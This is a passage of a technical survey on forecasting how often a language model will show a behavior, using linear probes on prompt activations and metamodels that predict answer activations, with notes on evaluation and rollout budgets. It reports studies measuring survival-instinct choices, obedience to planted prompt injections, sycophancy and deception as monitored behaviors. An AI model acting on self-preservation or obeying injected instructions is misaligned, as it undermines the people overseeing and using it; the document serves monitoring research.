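None of these 2026 experiments compares trait scores for a range of system prompts with how often answers sampled under each prompt show the trait. He and Jiralerspong come closer by testing prompt-time activations against judged rollouts, but they use probes trained on labeled answers instead of trait directions.

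## Training a probe to predict how often a behavior will occur

A *probe* is a small model, usually linear, that researchers train to predict something from activations. A probe trained on sampled behavior rates outputs a probability, which a trait score doesn't provide. But researchers must first generate and judge rollouts to measure those rates.

### The procedure

1. Collect $n$ contexts like those the forecast will have to cover.
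2. Run the model over each context $c_i$ once and save its activation vector $a(c_i)$ at a chosen layer and token.
3. Sample $K$ rollouts from each context, and let $k_i$ be the number of positives.
4. Fit a logistic regression that turns the activations into a forecast of $k_i/K$.
5. Compare forecasts with sampled rates on contexts that played no part in the fitting.

The logistic regression has one weight for each number in the activation vector, plus a constant $b$. Its forecast always lies between 0 and 1:

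$$f(c) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(w \cdot a(c) + b)}}$$

Fitting means choosing $w$ and $b$ to minimize

$$-\sum_{i=1}^{n}\Big[k_i \log f(c_i) + (K-k_i)\log\big(1-f(c_i)\big)\Big] + \lambda \lVert w \rVert^2$$

The sum is smallest when the forecasts make the observed counts most probable. For a context with 3 positives in 10 rollouts, a forecast of 0.3 adds 6.1 to the sum, 0.5 adds 6.9, and 0.01 adds 13.9. *Where to Spend Rollouts* (2026) fits a linear probe with this kind of loss to predict how often a model will solve each of its training problems.

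The last term, called regularization, penalizes large weights. An activation vector has thousands of entries, so with only a few hundred contexts, an unpenalized probe can match every training label by fitting coincidental patterns. The penalty strength $\lambda$ has to be chosen on a held-out part of the training data, because choosing it on the test contexts would overstate the probe's accuracy.

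Related contexts must also stay on the same side of the split. If one rewording of a request is in the training set and another is in the test set, the probe can score well by recognizing the request. *Disentangling Task Difficulty from Run-Level Failure in Agent Failure Prediction* (2026) keeps all runs of a task together for this reason. An operator who wants forecasts for new system prompts should hold out entire system prompts, not just some of the user messages sent under each one. That paper also checks its pipeline on shuffled labels and random noise, where a sound pipeline should do no better than chance.

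### Where to read, and how much to sample

The last token before the answer is usually the best place to read activations, because attention lets it draw on everything earlier. *Language Models Can Predict Their Own Behavior* (Ashok and May, 2025) trained probes at every token of a question. Probes in the first quarter of the question did little better than chance, and accuracy jumped at the final tokens. Averaging activations over the whole prompt works less well than using the last token. In *Robust Length Prediction* (Wang, Qian and colleagues, 2026), forecasts of answer length were off by an average of 76 tokens with averaged activations and 64 with the last token on one model, and by 58 and 49 on another. The chat template adds a few fixed tokens after the user's message, and *LLMs Encode Their Failures* (Lugoloobi, Foster and colleagues, 2026) tunes which of them to use.

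A probe that reads activations at the end of the system prompt needs to be trained on the configuration rate, sampled over many user messages, because those activations can't depend on the user's message. Each system prompt then supplies only one training example, no matter how many rollouts it took to label. In all the experiments described below, the probes read activations after the user's message, so the experiments test forecasts of context rates.

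Early layers make poor inputs, but the best layer depends on the target. In *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025) found that the length of an answer was easiest to predict from middle layers and its choice of words from later ones. Ashok and May found that neither middle nor late layers were better in general. The layer is therefore best chosen on the same inner split as $\lambda$.

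Nonlinear probes improve little on linear ones. Kortukov and colleagues tried a network with 1,024 hidden units on their behavior forecasts, and it typically reduced the error by a few hundredths at most. Dong and colleagues used only small networks, and performance stopped improving before 128 hidden units. More flexible probes also overfit more easily, so a linear probe is a sensible default.

Because a fit over many contexts averages out the noise in their labels, a probe needs few rollouts per context. To see how few, suppose the budget is $B = nK$ rollouts, the probe has $d$ weights, and $\tau^2$ is the variance in true rates that no linear probe could explain. In ordinary linear regression with many more contexts than weights, the error from fitting to a finite sample is roughly

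$$\frac{d}{n}\left(\tau^2 + \frac{\mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]}{K}\right) = \frac{d}{B}\left(K\tau^2 + \mathbb{E}[r(1-r)]\right)$$

This grows with $K$, so if new contexts cost nothing, one rollout from each is best, however noisy the individual labels. (Near a true rate of 0.1, *Effectiveness of Hidden-State Probes for Localizing Reasoning Failures* (2026) puts the standard deviation of even an eight-rollout label at 0.099.)

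Wang and colleagues predicted answer lengths and tested whether to use more prompts or more answers per prompt, keeping the total number of answers fixed. On math problems, one answer per prompt was best. On long documents, three answers from each of about 1,260 prompts gave an error of 58 tokens, against 65 for the same type of predictor trained on one answer from every prompt. On chat, repeated answers reduced the error by only about two tokens. An occasional answer runs to three or four times the usual length, which can badly distort a label based on one answer. Yes/no verdicts have no such outliers, so repeated answers probably help less when predicting behaviors.

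As for the number of contexts, Ashok and May found that fewer than a thousand often sufficed.

### Forecasting six behaviors sentence by sentence

Kortukov and colleagues ran the most complete test of such probes on behaviors that safety researchers care about. They used four open reasoning models: DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B, Qwen3-14B, gpt-oss-20b and QwQ-32B. A reasoning model writes a chain of thought, also called a reasoning trace, before its final answer.

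| Behavior | What counts as a positive | Judge |
|---|---|---|
| Myopic reward | Choosing a smaller reward now over a larger one later | Letter of the chosen option |
| Survival instinct | Choosing the option that favors self-preservation | Letter of the chosen option |
| Wealth seeking | Choosing the option that favors monetary gain | Letter of the chosen option |
| Refusal | Giving substantial help with a harmful request | A judge model |
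| Prompt injection | Obeying an instruction planted in the user's data | A telltale string in the answer |
| Sycophancy | Siding with a user whom forum readers had judged to be in the wrong | The verdict in the answer |

Each behavior had 100 prompts for training and another 100 for evaluation. The model wrote ten responses to each prompt, and a program split every response into sentences. The model then wrote ten new continuations from the end of each sentence (the paper's appendix gives 30 for the DeepSeek model), and the share that showed the behavior became the label for that point. A response of 30 sentences needs 300 continuations, so 100 prompts with ten responses of that length each would need 300,000. This resampling took between 4 and 40 hours per model and behavior on one to four data-center GPUs. Training the linear probe took seconds to minutes on an ordinary processor.

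The probes' average errors were 0.2 to 0.3 for the multiple-choice behaviors and typically 0.1 to 0.2 for the free-form ones. In every combination of model and behavior, the error was clearly smaller than that from always forecasting the average rate. The probes' accuracy at predicting the more likely outcome ranged from 64% to 91%, and exceeded 70% in 20 of the 24 combinations.

When a behavior is rare, a probe can easily score high accuracy at predicting the likelier outcome. On the test prompts, gpt-oss-20b chose the wealth-seeking option only 7.7% of the time, so its rate can exceed one half on at most 15% of them. Always predicting "unlikely" would therefore be right on at least 85% of the prompts.

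The scores also combine readings from the whole response, including the final answer, where the behavior is already in the text. So they are weak evidence of accuracy at the end of the prompt, which is probably lower.

A further experiment tested whether the probes can distinguish between continuations of the same prompt. The model wrote ten candidates for each next sentence, a nonlinear probe scored them, and a program kept the one with the highest or lowest forecast. For Qwen3-14B, keeping the highest raised the rate of myopic choices from 26% to 77%, and keeping the lowest reduced it to 4%. All ten candidates follow the same text, so a probe that detected only the prompt's topic could not have produced this effect. Some of the effect may come from the last few sentences, where choosing a candidate can amount to choosing the model's final answer.

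### Detecting a behavior and predicting one

A probe can score well by picking up either traces of a behavior in text the model has already written or signs of what the model is likely to write later. Kortukov and colleagues call the activation patterns behind the first *detection features* and those behind the second *prediction features*.

For comparison, they trained a second linear probe of the same form using only activations from final answers. By then the behavior has usually either happened or not, so this probe learns to detect it. They then used both probes to forecast the outcome from the early, middle and late parts of the reasoning. The detection probe was significantly worse for all six behaviors. The gap narrowed toward the end of the reasoning and disappeared in the final answer.

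Kortukov and colleagues conclude that models represent past and future behavior differently. Their experiment shows that a probe trained for detection forecasts poorly, but there could be simpler reasons for this. Labels taken from finished answers are nearly all 0 or 1, so the detection probe had few examples of intermediate rates, such as 0.4, to learn from. Reasoning also differs in style from final answers, which could shift all of the probe's outputs up or down even if the underlying direction were the same. Refitting only the detection probe's slope and constant on reasoning text would help separate these explanations.

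A probe trained on finished answers may detect sycophancy almost perfectly but still predict poorly whether a prompt will lead to it. A forecasting probe therefore needs to be trained on activations from the position where it will be used, labeled with what the model did afterwards. *Why2Speak* (2026) similarly notes that probes at the end of a chain of thought may only recover what the model has just written.

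Trait directions have the same weakness because they also come from finished answers. They are differences between average activations, which Kortukov and colleagues give as the standard example of a detection feature. Their result gives a reason to expect that trait scores will forecast poorly, although they did not test scores measured at the end of a system prompt.

### What a probe can read before the answer begins

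Several groups have trained probes at the end of the prompt itself. Dong and colleagues looked for six properties of the coming answer:

- its length, and the number of reasoning steps in it;
- which animal a story would feature, and which option the model would choose after explaining itself;
- whether an answer would be correct, and whether the model's verdict on a factual claim would match the truth.

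The experiments covered four chat models of 7 to 8 billion parameters and their base models. Forecasts of length and step count correlated strongly with the actual values for the chat models and more weakly for the base models. The probes predicted the other four properties better than chance in both. Accuracy fell on new datasets for the same task but stayed above chance, which suggests that the probes had learned more than the quirks of one dataset. Probes worked better on larger models within a family.

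Each label in these experiments came from a single greedy answer, so the experiments don't measure rates. Dong and colleagues also balanced the classes, so the probes never had to predict an uncommon outcome.

Dong and colleagues call the phenomenon "response planning". When asked to estimate the length of their own answers, the models did far worse than the probes. *Where's the Plan?* (2026) trained linear probes to predict a specific later token in ordinary text, rather than a broad property of an answer, and eight tokens ahead they did no better than guessing from word frequencies. Probes may be able to predict broad properties because these follow from the kind of question, which wouldn't require the model to have planned anything.

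Work on answer length shows more clearly how much a probe can read from activations. In *How Much is Left?*, Merzouk, Carpov and colleagues (2026) trained linear probes on three models to predict answer length from activations at the last token of the prompt. On natural-language tasks, the probes' error was 0.57 to 0.88 times the error from always guessing the median length. For Llama-3.1-8B on grade-school math, the probe was off by 42 tokens on average, compared with 59 for the median guess.

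No forecast from the prompt could have brought that error to zero, because the same prompt produces answers of different lengths. Merzouk and colleagues sampled ten answers per prompt and found that the median length of nine missed the length of the tenth by 35 tokens on average. If that is taken as the lowest achievable error, the probe closed about 69% of the gap between it and the error of a constant guess. A regression on prompt length and word counts closed about half as much, so a good part of the signal is in the wording of the question. They excluded answers longer than 1,024 tokens, which removed about a third of Llama's answers on the set with the longest reasoning.

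Ashok and May study behaviors closest to those an operator would worry about. They instructed Llama-3.1-8B to refuse malicious requests and trained a probe on the model's activations at the end of the prompt to predict whether it would refuse. The probe gave a forecast only when its confidence passed a threshold. It gave one for 83% of requests and was right more than 90% of the time. When predicting whether the model would decline to answer an unanswerable question, the probe was confident enough in only 15% of cases in one dataset and 44% in another. It could also predict some failures to follow a required format. *Code Correctness Is Linearly Decodable from LLM Hidden States Before Generation* (2026) reports similar success in predicting whether code will pass its tests.

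The outcomes of malicious requests are probably easy to predict because the request itself nearly determines them. Ashok and May also found that probes did slightly worse on prompts that led to longer answers, which leave more room for the outcome to change.

### When the outcome depends on the reasoning

Reasoning models may write thousands of tokens before they answer. *Where Do Reasoning Models Refuse?* (Yamaguchi, Etheridge and Arditi, 2025) measured how much those tokens determine whether the model refuses. Four models each wrote five reasoning traces for each of 2,446 harmful or borderline requests, then five answers from each trace. In all four models, answers from the same trace agreed much more closely than answers from different traces for the same request, so the prompt alone did not determine whether the model refused. For gpt-oss-20b, the trace almost completely determined whether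 it refused.

On prompts where the reasoning trace made the most difference, its first sentence often decided whether DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B complied or refused. One prompt asked for help with identity theft. When the reasoning opened with "I'm trying to figure out how someone might", the model complied almost fully in 15 continuations. When it opened with "someone is asking me how to", the model refused in all 15. In gpt-oss-20b, the outcome settled more gradually.

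Suppose two such openings are equally likely, and one always leads to the behavior while the other never does. The context rate is 0.5, so a perfect forecast at the end of the prompt is 0.5. Its squared error on any single rollout is still 0.25, because the decoding program has not yet sampled the opening. A reading one sentence later could bring that error close to zero. The difference matters to a monitor that has to stop individual bad answers, but not to an operator who only wants the rate.

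The rate may also be harder to read from the activations because it depends on reasoning that the model has not yet done. This would fit what Lugoloobi and colleagues found when they predicted how often gpt-oss-20b would solve math problems. As they raised its reasoning effort from low to high, the rank correlation between predicted and sampled success rates fell from 0.58 to 0.40. Some of the drop may come from the labels, since each was estimated from only five rollouts and the model solved more problems at high effort, which left less variation to rank.

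Forecasts of answer length also change as the model writes. Merzouk and colleagues found that their probe's estimate of the remaining length rose by 73 tokens on average when Qwen3-4B wrote "Wait" in the middle of a solution. They caution that the probe may just have learned to react to that word.

A probe can sometimes read a model's decision from its activations before the model starts reasoning. In *Therefore I am. I Think*, Esakkiraja, Akhiyarov and colleagues (2026) predicted whether two reasoning models would call an external tool, such as a search engine. Before the first reasoning token, a linear probe ranked a random tool-call case above a random no-call case more than 90% of the time. Its prediction matched the one read at the end of the reasoning in over 80% of cases. The prompt lists the available tools, so it is often clear from the start whether one fits the request. By contrast,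 *Why2Speak* found that the choice between acting and abstaining became readable only late in the reasoning.

Yamaguchi and colleagues point out that a model could work out its decision afresh in each response and always reach the same one. Agreement among all ten responses to a prompt therefore doesn't imply that the model had in effect decided before it started to reason, as Kortukov and colleagues suggest it does. So a probe at the prompt's last token can fail to predict the context rate even when that rate is almost exactly 0 or 1.

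## Forecasting the activations of an answer before it is written

A probe trained on prompt activations forecasts only the behavior it was trained to predict, so an operator who wants forecasts for both refusal and sycophancy has to judge rollouts for each. Probes trained on finished answers are easier to obtain, but they work poorly on activations from before the answer. He and Jiralerspong try to avoid both problems by first forecasting the activations of the coming answer, then applying a probe trained on real answers to that forecast.

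### Two stages, many behaviors

Answers differ in length, so the forecast needs a target of fixed size. He and Jiralerspong use the average activation over the answer's tokens, $\bar a(x)$. The first stage is a function $m$ that takes the activations over the context and forecasts this average across rollouts:

$$m(c) \approx \mathbb{E}_{x \sim p(\cdot \mid c)}\left[\bar a(x)\right]$$

The second stage is a logistic regression of the same form as a direct probe, but with weights $w$ and constant $b$ fitted to real answers. With $\sigma$ for the logistic function, the forecast is

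$$f(c) = \sigma\big(w \cdot m(c) + b\big)$$

Training $m$ requires rollouts but no judge, because its targets are activations that the model computes anyway. Only the second stage needs labels. Once $m$ is trained, adding a behavior takes one set of labeled answers and one logistic regression, without changing $m$.

Wang, Isola and Cheung (2026), in *The Truth Lies Somewhere in the Middle (of the Generated Tokens)*, give a reason to average activations over the answer. They gave Qwen3-14B captions of 1,024 Wikipedia images, asked it to imagine each scene, and checked whether captions of similar-looking images produced similar activations. The average over 128 generated tokens scored 0.410 (1 is perfect agreement), higher than any single token. The average over the prompt's tokens scored only 0.184, although the prompt contained the whole caption. Writing about the scene apparently made the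 caption's content easier to read from the activations.

A forecast of the answer's activations can't contain more information than the prompt activations it comes from. If the first stage is linear, $m(c) = M a(c) + m_0$, the two stages collapse into one:

$$w \cdot m(c) + b = (M^\top w) \cdot a(c) + (w \cdot m_0 + b)$$

This is an ordinary linear probe on the prompt. Fitting it through $M$ can still find better weights than fitting it directly, because $M$ can be learned from a huge number of unlabeled answers. With enough labeled contexts, a direct fit should do as well.

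### The data and the four forecasters

He and Jiralerspong took 500,000 prompts from LMSYS-Chat-1M, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and had Qwen3.5-9B answer each one four times at temperature 1. That made two million answers of up to 4,096 tokens. They read both prompts and answers at layer 18, which had given the best forecasts in a trial with 10,000 prompts, and trained four kinds of forecaster, which they call metamodels:

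- Ridge regression is linear regression with a penalty on large weights. It reads the activation at the last prompt token.
- The MLP is an ordinary neural network with 134 million weights. A program cuts the prompt into 32 consecutive stretches and averages the activations in each, and the network learns how much weight to give each stretch. Training minimizes the squared distance to the mean of the four rollouts.
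- The Gaussian forecaster puts a bell-shaped spread around the MLP's forecast. The overall width can vary with the prompt.
- The flow, with 353 million weights, turns random noise into samples of possible answer activations. It reads the same 32 stretches as the MLP.

To train the flow, a program draws a noise vector $\varepsilon$, a real answer activation $y$ and a number $t$ between 0 and 1, and mixes them into $y_t = (1-t)\varepsilon + t y$. The network $u$ learns to predict the direction from the noise to the answer by minimizing

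$$\mathbb{E}\left\lVert u(y_t, t, c) - (y - \varepsilon) \right\rVert^2$$

The flow draws each sample by starting from fresh noise and following the predicted direction in 32 small steps. Different starting points give different samples, and their average is the flow's forecast of the mean.

The ridge forecaster is similar to the method in an earlier preprint that shares an author, *Affine Anticipation* (Jiralerspong, Ramanathan and colleagues, 2026). According to He and Jiralerspong, that method predicted an averaged answer activation from the activation at the last context token. The preprint's subtitle describes answer representations as "largely linearly predictable from context". The newer paper adds forecasts of the spread, several rollouts per prompt, and tests on unfamiliar kinds of prompt.

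### How close the forecasts come

The main score is $R^2$, computed over all 4,096 coordinates together. If $\bar A_i$ is the mean activation over the sampled answers to prompt $i$, $\hat\mu_i$ is its forecast, and $\bar A$ is the average over all prompts, then

$$R^2 = 1 - \frac{\sum_i \lVert \hat\mu_i - \bar A_i \rVert^2}{\sum_i \lVert \bar A_i - \bar A \rVert^2}$$

He and Jiralerspong tested the forecasters on 3,000 held-out chat prompts and on two datasets not used in training. One was IFEval, a set of 541 prompts that test whether a model follows explicit instructions. The other was 2,660 prompts from the catalog of strange model behavior in *WeirdChat*. Chowdhury, Laidlaw and colleagues (2026) compiled that catalog by automatically searching for single user messages that made any of six open-weight models do something odd or harmful, such as encouraging self-harm or answering an English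 question in Russian. Qwen3.5-9B was not among the six.

| Forecaster and input | Chat prompts | WeirdChat | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ridge, last token | 0.784 | 0.610 | 0.500 |
| MLP, last token | 0.842 | 0.664 | 0.538 |
| MLP, 32 stretches | 0.874 | 0.731 | 0.684 |
| MLP, every token | 0.881 | 0.759 | 0.718 |
| Flow, 32 stretches | 0.852 | 0.729 | 0.671 |
| Flow, every token | 0.860 | 0.752 | 0.712 |

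The "largely linear" description fits ordinary chat, where ridge regression explains 78% of the variance, better than it fits IFEval. On IFEval, replacing ridge regression with an MLP on the same last token adds only 0.04, while giving the MLP the whole prompt adds another 0.18. The last token's vector may in principle identify the whole prompt, but these networks evidently couldn't extract all the relevant details from it. The last token is still a sensible input for a linear readout, because ridge regression did better with it than with the 32 stretches or the overall average.

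Ridge regression beat both neural networks when there were few training prompts, but with more prompts it leveled off while they kept improving. The MLP that reads the last token improved from about 0.76 with 10,000 prompts to 0.84 with 500,000, or roughly 0.015 per doubling. Extra rollouts per prompt helped little by comparison, and most of that gain came from the first eight rollouts.

Sampling noise in the four-rollout targets makes the scores in the table a little too low. Ridge regression scored 0.792 with 100,000 training prompts and test targets averaged over sixteen rollouts, but 0.784 with 500,000 training prompts and test targets averaged over four. Extra training data is unlikely to have made the regression worse, so the noisier targets probably explain the drop.

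The project used about 1,300 GPU-hours on recent Nvidia hardware, including preliminary and failed runs. Collecting activations took about 400 of them, and training and comparing the main forecasters took about 500. The cross-model experiments took another 80, and the tests on unfamiliar prompts and on behaviors took 30. Building a single forecaster would use much less compute, but would use most of it before anyone had labeled a behavior.

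### Forecasting the spread of the answers

Even a perfect forecast of the mean activation isn't enough to recover a behavior rate. The rate is the average of the probe's output over answers, which differs from the probe's output for the mean activation. Suppose the probe's score $w \cdot \bar a + b$ is 4 for one answer in ten and $-4$ for the rest. The probe then outputs probabilities of 0.98 and 0.02, which average 0.11 over all the answers. But the average score is $-3.2$, for which the probe outputs 0.04, about a third of the right value.

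The Gaussian and the flow address this problem by producing many possible answer activations. The probe scores each one, and a program averages the scores. In the example, a Gaussian with the correct mean and variance gives 0.14, much closer to 0.11. With twice the correct variance, it gives 0.20.

The actual forecasts were too wide on every test set. In the next table, the variance ratio is the forecast variance among answers to the same prompt divided by the observed variance, so 1 is ideal. The rank correlation measures how well the forecasts rank prompts by how much their answers vary.

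| Test set | Variance ratio, Gaussian | Variance ratio, flow | Rank correlation, Gaussian | Rank correlation, flow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chat prompts | 1.53 | 1.30 | 0.83 | 0.69 |
| WeirdChat | 1.96 | 1.86 | 0.61 | 0.63 |
| IFEval | 1.55 | 1.83 | 0.68 | 0.61 |

One likely reason for the excess is that the forecast distribution has to cover errors in the forecast mean as well as the real variation among answers, so it is too wide when the mean is right. But the ratios describe total variance, and the variance along one behavior's direction could be off by a different factor.

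He and Jiralerspong also computed the energy score, which rewards a forecast distribution for lying close to the real answers and penalizes it for being too narrow or too wide:

$$\mathbb{E}\lVert X - Y \rVert - \tfrac{1}{2}\,\mathbb{E}\lVert X - X' \rVert$$

Here $X$ and $X'$ are independent draws from the forecast, $Y$ is a real answer's activation, and a lower score is better. The Gaussian did better on chat prompts and the more complex flow did better on the other two sets, but their scores never differed by more than 3%.

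### From forecast activations to behaviors

For the behavior test, He and Jiralerspong used the WeirdChat prompts and had OpenAI's GPT-6 Luna judge all 10,640 answers. The labels covered four groups: any target behavior, safety failures, self-harm or eating disorders, and deception or false claims of capability. They did not extensively check these labels against human ones. They trained new forecasters on the 500,000 chat prompts plus 1,596 WeirdChat prompts, fitted linear probes to real answers, and tested the forecasters and probes together on 532 held-out prompts.

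He and Jiralerspong compared the forecasts with a direct probe on the prompt's activations. This baseline was strong because they chose it from several linear and nonlinear candidates with different inputs. They also ran a probe on the real answers, as a reference for what can be read once the answer exists. A forecast from the prompt can't be expected to match that reference, because it must give all four answers to a prompt the same probability, even if only one of them shows the behavior.

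One of their two measures was the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the top-scored answers are mostly true positives. By this measure, the MLP's forecast beat the direct probe in all four groups, though some gains were small. The groups overlap, so these are not four independent successes. The other measure was the chance that a random positive answer gets a higher score than a random negative one. At least one forecaster beat the direct probe in every group by this measure too, but it was a different one each time:

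| Behavior group | Best forecaster |
|---|---|
| Any target behavior | Gaussian |
| Safety failures | Flow |
| Self-harm or eating disorders | MLP |
| Deception or false capability | Ridge |

Choosing the best of four forecasters after seeing the results favors the forecasts, and if the four were about equally good, we might expect a different one to win in each group. The ridge result is still interesting because ridge regression followed by a linear probe is itself a linear probe on the last prompt token, and the direct method had that kind of probe among its candidates. If the advantage is real, it comes from better weights, learned from two million unlabeled answers.

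Averaging over a forecast distribution did not consistently improve on the MLP's mean, despite the reason given above to expect that it would. Both measures depend only on the order of the scores, so a correction that raised every forecast from about a third of the true rate to the true rate would not improve either one. The results therefore support using such forecasts to rank prompts, but they don't establish that the forecast probabilities are accurate.

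The choice of prompts also limits the conclusions. Chowdhury and colleagues searched for prompts that trigger strange behavior and kept those that did so in anywhere from about 1% of responses to nearly all of them, so the behaviors are probably more common on these prompts than in ordinary use. They also grouped similar prompts into more than 1,300 patterns, so the 2,660 prompts would average about two per pattern if they cover every pattern. He and Jiralerspong split the data by prompt, so a test prompt may well have closely resembled one in the training set. That would make both the forecasts and the direct probe look better than they would on prompts unlike those in the training set.

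### Why a high R² can hide a poor behavior forecast

The $R^2$ of a whole activation vector is a weighted average. Split the activation space into perpendicular directions, let $s_j$ be the share of the variance between prompts that lies along direction $j$, and let $R_j^2$ be the accuracy along that direction. Then

$$R^2 = \sum_j s_j R_j^2$$

An $R^2$ of 0.874 leaves 12.6% of the variance unexplained. If a sycophancy probe's direction accounts for 1% of the variance, the forecast could miss sycophancy completely and still reach 0.874.

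Much of the variance probably comes from features like topic, language and format. Answer length may also contribute, since Merzouk and colleagues predicted the number of remaining tokens from a model's activations with a linear probe. A forecaster that predicts these features correctly will score well on varied chat prompts. When an operator compares two system prompts for the same shopping assistant, the contexts differ much less in these features, and more of the remaining difference may be hard to predict.

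A second test shows that $R^2$ can be a poor measure of how well forecasts distinguish similar prompts. He and Jiralerspong matched each forecast to the prompt whose real answers had the nearest mean activation. The MLP's forecasts matched the right prompt 95% of the time on IFEval but only 53% of the time on WeirdChat, where its $R^2$ was higher. The task is harder on WeirdChat because it has five times as many candidates and many similar prompts. But an operator needs to tell similar prompts apart if one wording triggers a behavior and a close variant doesn't.

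Averaging activations over the answer can also dilute a behavior that appears in only part of it. In one WeirdChat example, DeepSeek-V4-Flash answered an English question in Russian, which affected every token of the answer, so the average activation should shift a lot. In another, a model recommended a grout cleaner and then made a sexual advance, and the cleaning advice pulls the average toward that of a normal answer. A single harmful sentence in a long answer would be even harder to detect in the average, and harder to forecast from the prompt.

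### Whether the forecast reads the model or the prompt

In one experiment, He and Jiralerspong ran each prompt through an older model, Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and used its activations to forecast the answer activations of two target models, Qwen3.5-9B and Google's Gemma-4-12B-it. For comparison, they trained the same forecasters on each target's own prompt activations.

| Target | Forecaster | $R^2$ from Qwen2.5 | $R^2$ from the target itself |
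|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | Ridge | 0.731 | 0.785 |
| Qwen3.5 | MLP | 0.806 | 0.856 |
| Qwen3.5 | Flow | 0.794 | 0.833 |
| Gemma 4 | Ridge | 0.752 | 0.771 |
| Gemma 4 | MLP | 0.819 | 0.846 |
| Gemma 4 | Flow | 0.800 | 0.829 |

Qwen2.5's activations keep between 93% and 98% of the $R^2$, which is less surprising in light of earlier work. *On Affine Homotopy Between Language Encoders* (2024) studied how well a linear map plus a constant can align the vectors that different networks compute for the same text, and found that this alignment is informative about how similarly the networks perform on other tasks. Two models that both capture a question's meaning may represent it in ways that a simple map can partly translate.

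Qwen2.5's activations depend on the prompt and on Qwen2.5's weights, and they contain nothing about how Qwen3.5 or Gemma 4 would respond. The forecaster learned how the target tends to respond by training on the target's answers. Most of its accuracy therefore seems to come from identifying the type of prompt and predicting the target's usual answer to that type. Any good representation of the text might be enough for this.

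Using the target's own activations reduces the MLP's unexplained variance by about a quarter for Qwen3.5, from 0.194 to 0.144, and by about 15% for Gemma 4. The improvement could come from information about how the target will answer. It could also arise only because vectors from the same network are easier to map onto one another, or because the newer models represent the prompts better than Qwen2.5 does.

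For Gemma 4, the forecasters learned roughly what the average answer to a prompt looks like but little about which prompts make the answers vary, whether they used activations from Qwen2.5 or from Gemma 4 itself. The Gaussian forecaster learned the same width for every prompt, so its rank correlation with the observed variance was near zero. The flow forecaster's correlation was 0.34 with Qwen2.5's activations and 0.37 with Gemma 4's own. In every case, the forecast variance was more than twice the observed variance.

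These experiments also test only how well activations can be forecast across models, not behavior. Two models can answer most prompts similarly but differ in how often they flatter users, and an $R^2$ dominated by topic and format would barely reflect that difference. A more informative test would retrain the target model to flatter users, then apply the old forecaster to the same prompts. A forecast made from Qwen2.5's activations could not change, because Qwen2.5 was not retrained. A forecast made from the target's own activations could, and the test would show whether it shifted toward more flattery.

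## Measuring accuracy against sampling and against text-only predictors

Qwen2.5's activations predicted other models' answers almost as well as those models' own activations did, so much of a readout's accuracy may come from the prompt. A readout's reported error or correlation is hard to interpret without results from simpler methods on the same test cases. These methods include guessing the average rate, training a classifier on the prompt's words, asking a model to predict the behavior, and sampling a few answers to count how often the behavior occurs.

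### A fair test

A fair comparison for new system prompts would go as follows:

1. Collect many configurations and set some aside before fitting anything, along with some of the user messages.
2. Label every test case with many rollouts, ideally ten times as many as the forecast is likely to be worth.
3. Fit and tune the readout and its trained rivals on the same training cases, and score the test cases once.
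4. Compare errors case by case, and estimate the uncertainty by resampling whole configurations, because contexts with the same system prompt tend to have similar errors.

Each rival tests a different explanation for the readout's accuracy:

| Rival forecast | What the readout rules out by beating it |
|---|---|
| Average rate in the training data | It can't tell configurations apart |
| Classifier that sees only the text | The wording gives the answer away |
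| The model's own prediction | Asking the model would do as well |
| Another model's prediction | General knowledge of AI assistants is enough |
| A few rollouts | A short sampling run would be as accurate |

Blandfort and Pawar (2026), in *Strangers to Themselves*, applied much of this protocol to predictions that don't use activations. They fixed their main claims before scoring the test set and dropped cases in which a model's behavior was too noisy or too constant to rank. They also estimated the highest correlation a predictor could reach, given the noise in the measured rates.

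### How many rollouts a forecast is worth

The fraction of positives among $n$ rollouts has an expected squared error of $p(1-p)/n$, where $p$ is the true rate. A forecast's expected squared error is the square of its root-mean-square error, or RMSE. Setting the two equal and solving for $n$ gives the *break-even sample size*, the number of rollouts that would be as accurate as the forecast:

$$n = \frac{p(1-p)}{\text{RMSE}^2}$$

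With an RMSE of 0.2 at $p = 0.5$, this is $0.25/0.04 = 6.25$, so the forecast is worth about six rollouts. Halving the error makes the forecast worth four times as many:

| RMSE | Break-even at $p = 0.5$ | Break-even at $p = 0.1$ |
|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | 2.8 | 1.0 |
| 0.2 | 6.3 | 2.3 |
| 0.1 | 25 | 9 |
| 0.05 | 100 | 36 |

When contexts have different rates, the average of $r(1-r)$ over them replaces $p(1-p)$. The formula also works for configuration rates if every rollout uses a fresh input, because each verdict is then a yes/no draw with probability $R$.

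All this assumes that the RMSE measures distance from the true rate. If it measures distance from labels based on $K$ rollouts, it includes the labels' own sampling noise, $p(1-p)/K$. Subtracting that noise gives

$$\frac{1}{n} = \frac{1}{n_{\text{measured}}} - \frac{1}{K}$$

If the RMSE of 0.2 came from ten-rollout labels, subtracting the label noise raises the forecast's worth from six rollouts to $1/(0.16 - 0.10) \approx 17$. With hundred-rollout labels, the same correction raises it only to 6.7. Ten-rollout labels also make it hard to distinguish very good forecasts. Without the correction, a forecast worth 50 rollouts would appear to be worth 8.3 and a perfect one 10, a difference that noise can easily hide. If each label uses ten times as many rollouts as the forecast is worth, label noise adds only a tenth to the squared error.

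Kortukov and colleagues found mean absolute errors of 0.2 to 0.3 for multiple-choice behaviors. RMSE is never smaller than mean absolute error, so after this correction those forecasts are no more accurate than sampling about 17 rollouts at an error of 0.2, or about 4 at 0.3.

The raw fraction is also a poor estimate when there are only a few rollouts. If rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1, a better estimate from $k$ positives in $n$ rollouts is $(k+1)/(n+2)$, which pulls the fraction toward the average rate. Its mean squared error is $1/(6(n+2))$, compared with $1/(6n)$ for the raw fraction. A forecast with an RMSE of 0.2 would then be about as accurate as the raw fraction from four rollouts, or the better estimate from two. The readout learned how the rates are spread from its training data, so the sampling baseline should use that information too.

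An average error over mostly common behaviors reveals little about the uncommon ones. Suppose forecasts are off by 0.2 in 90 contexts with rates near 0.5, and another 10 contexts have a true rate of 0.01. The overall RMSE is 0.190 if the forecasts for those ten are perfect, and 0.192 if they are all 0.10, ten times too high. Break-even sizes can also mislead when the behavior is rare. If the true rate is $p$, a forecast of zero has an RMSE of $p$, the same as an estimate from $(1-p)/p$ rollouts. At a rate of 0.001, that is 999 rollouts, although the forecast contains no information. Errors should therefore be reported separately for different ranges of the true rate, and relative to that rate when it is low.

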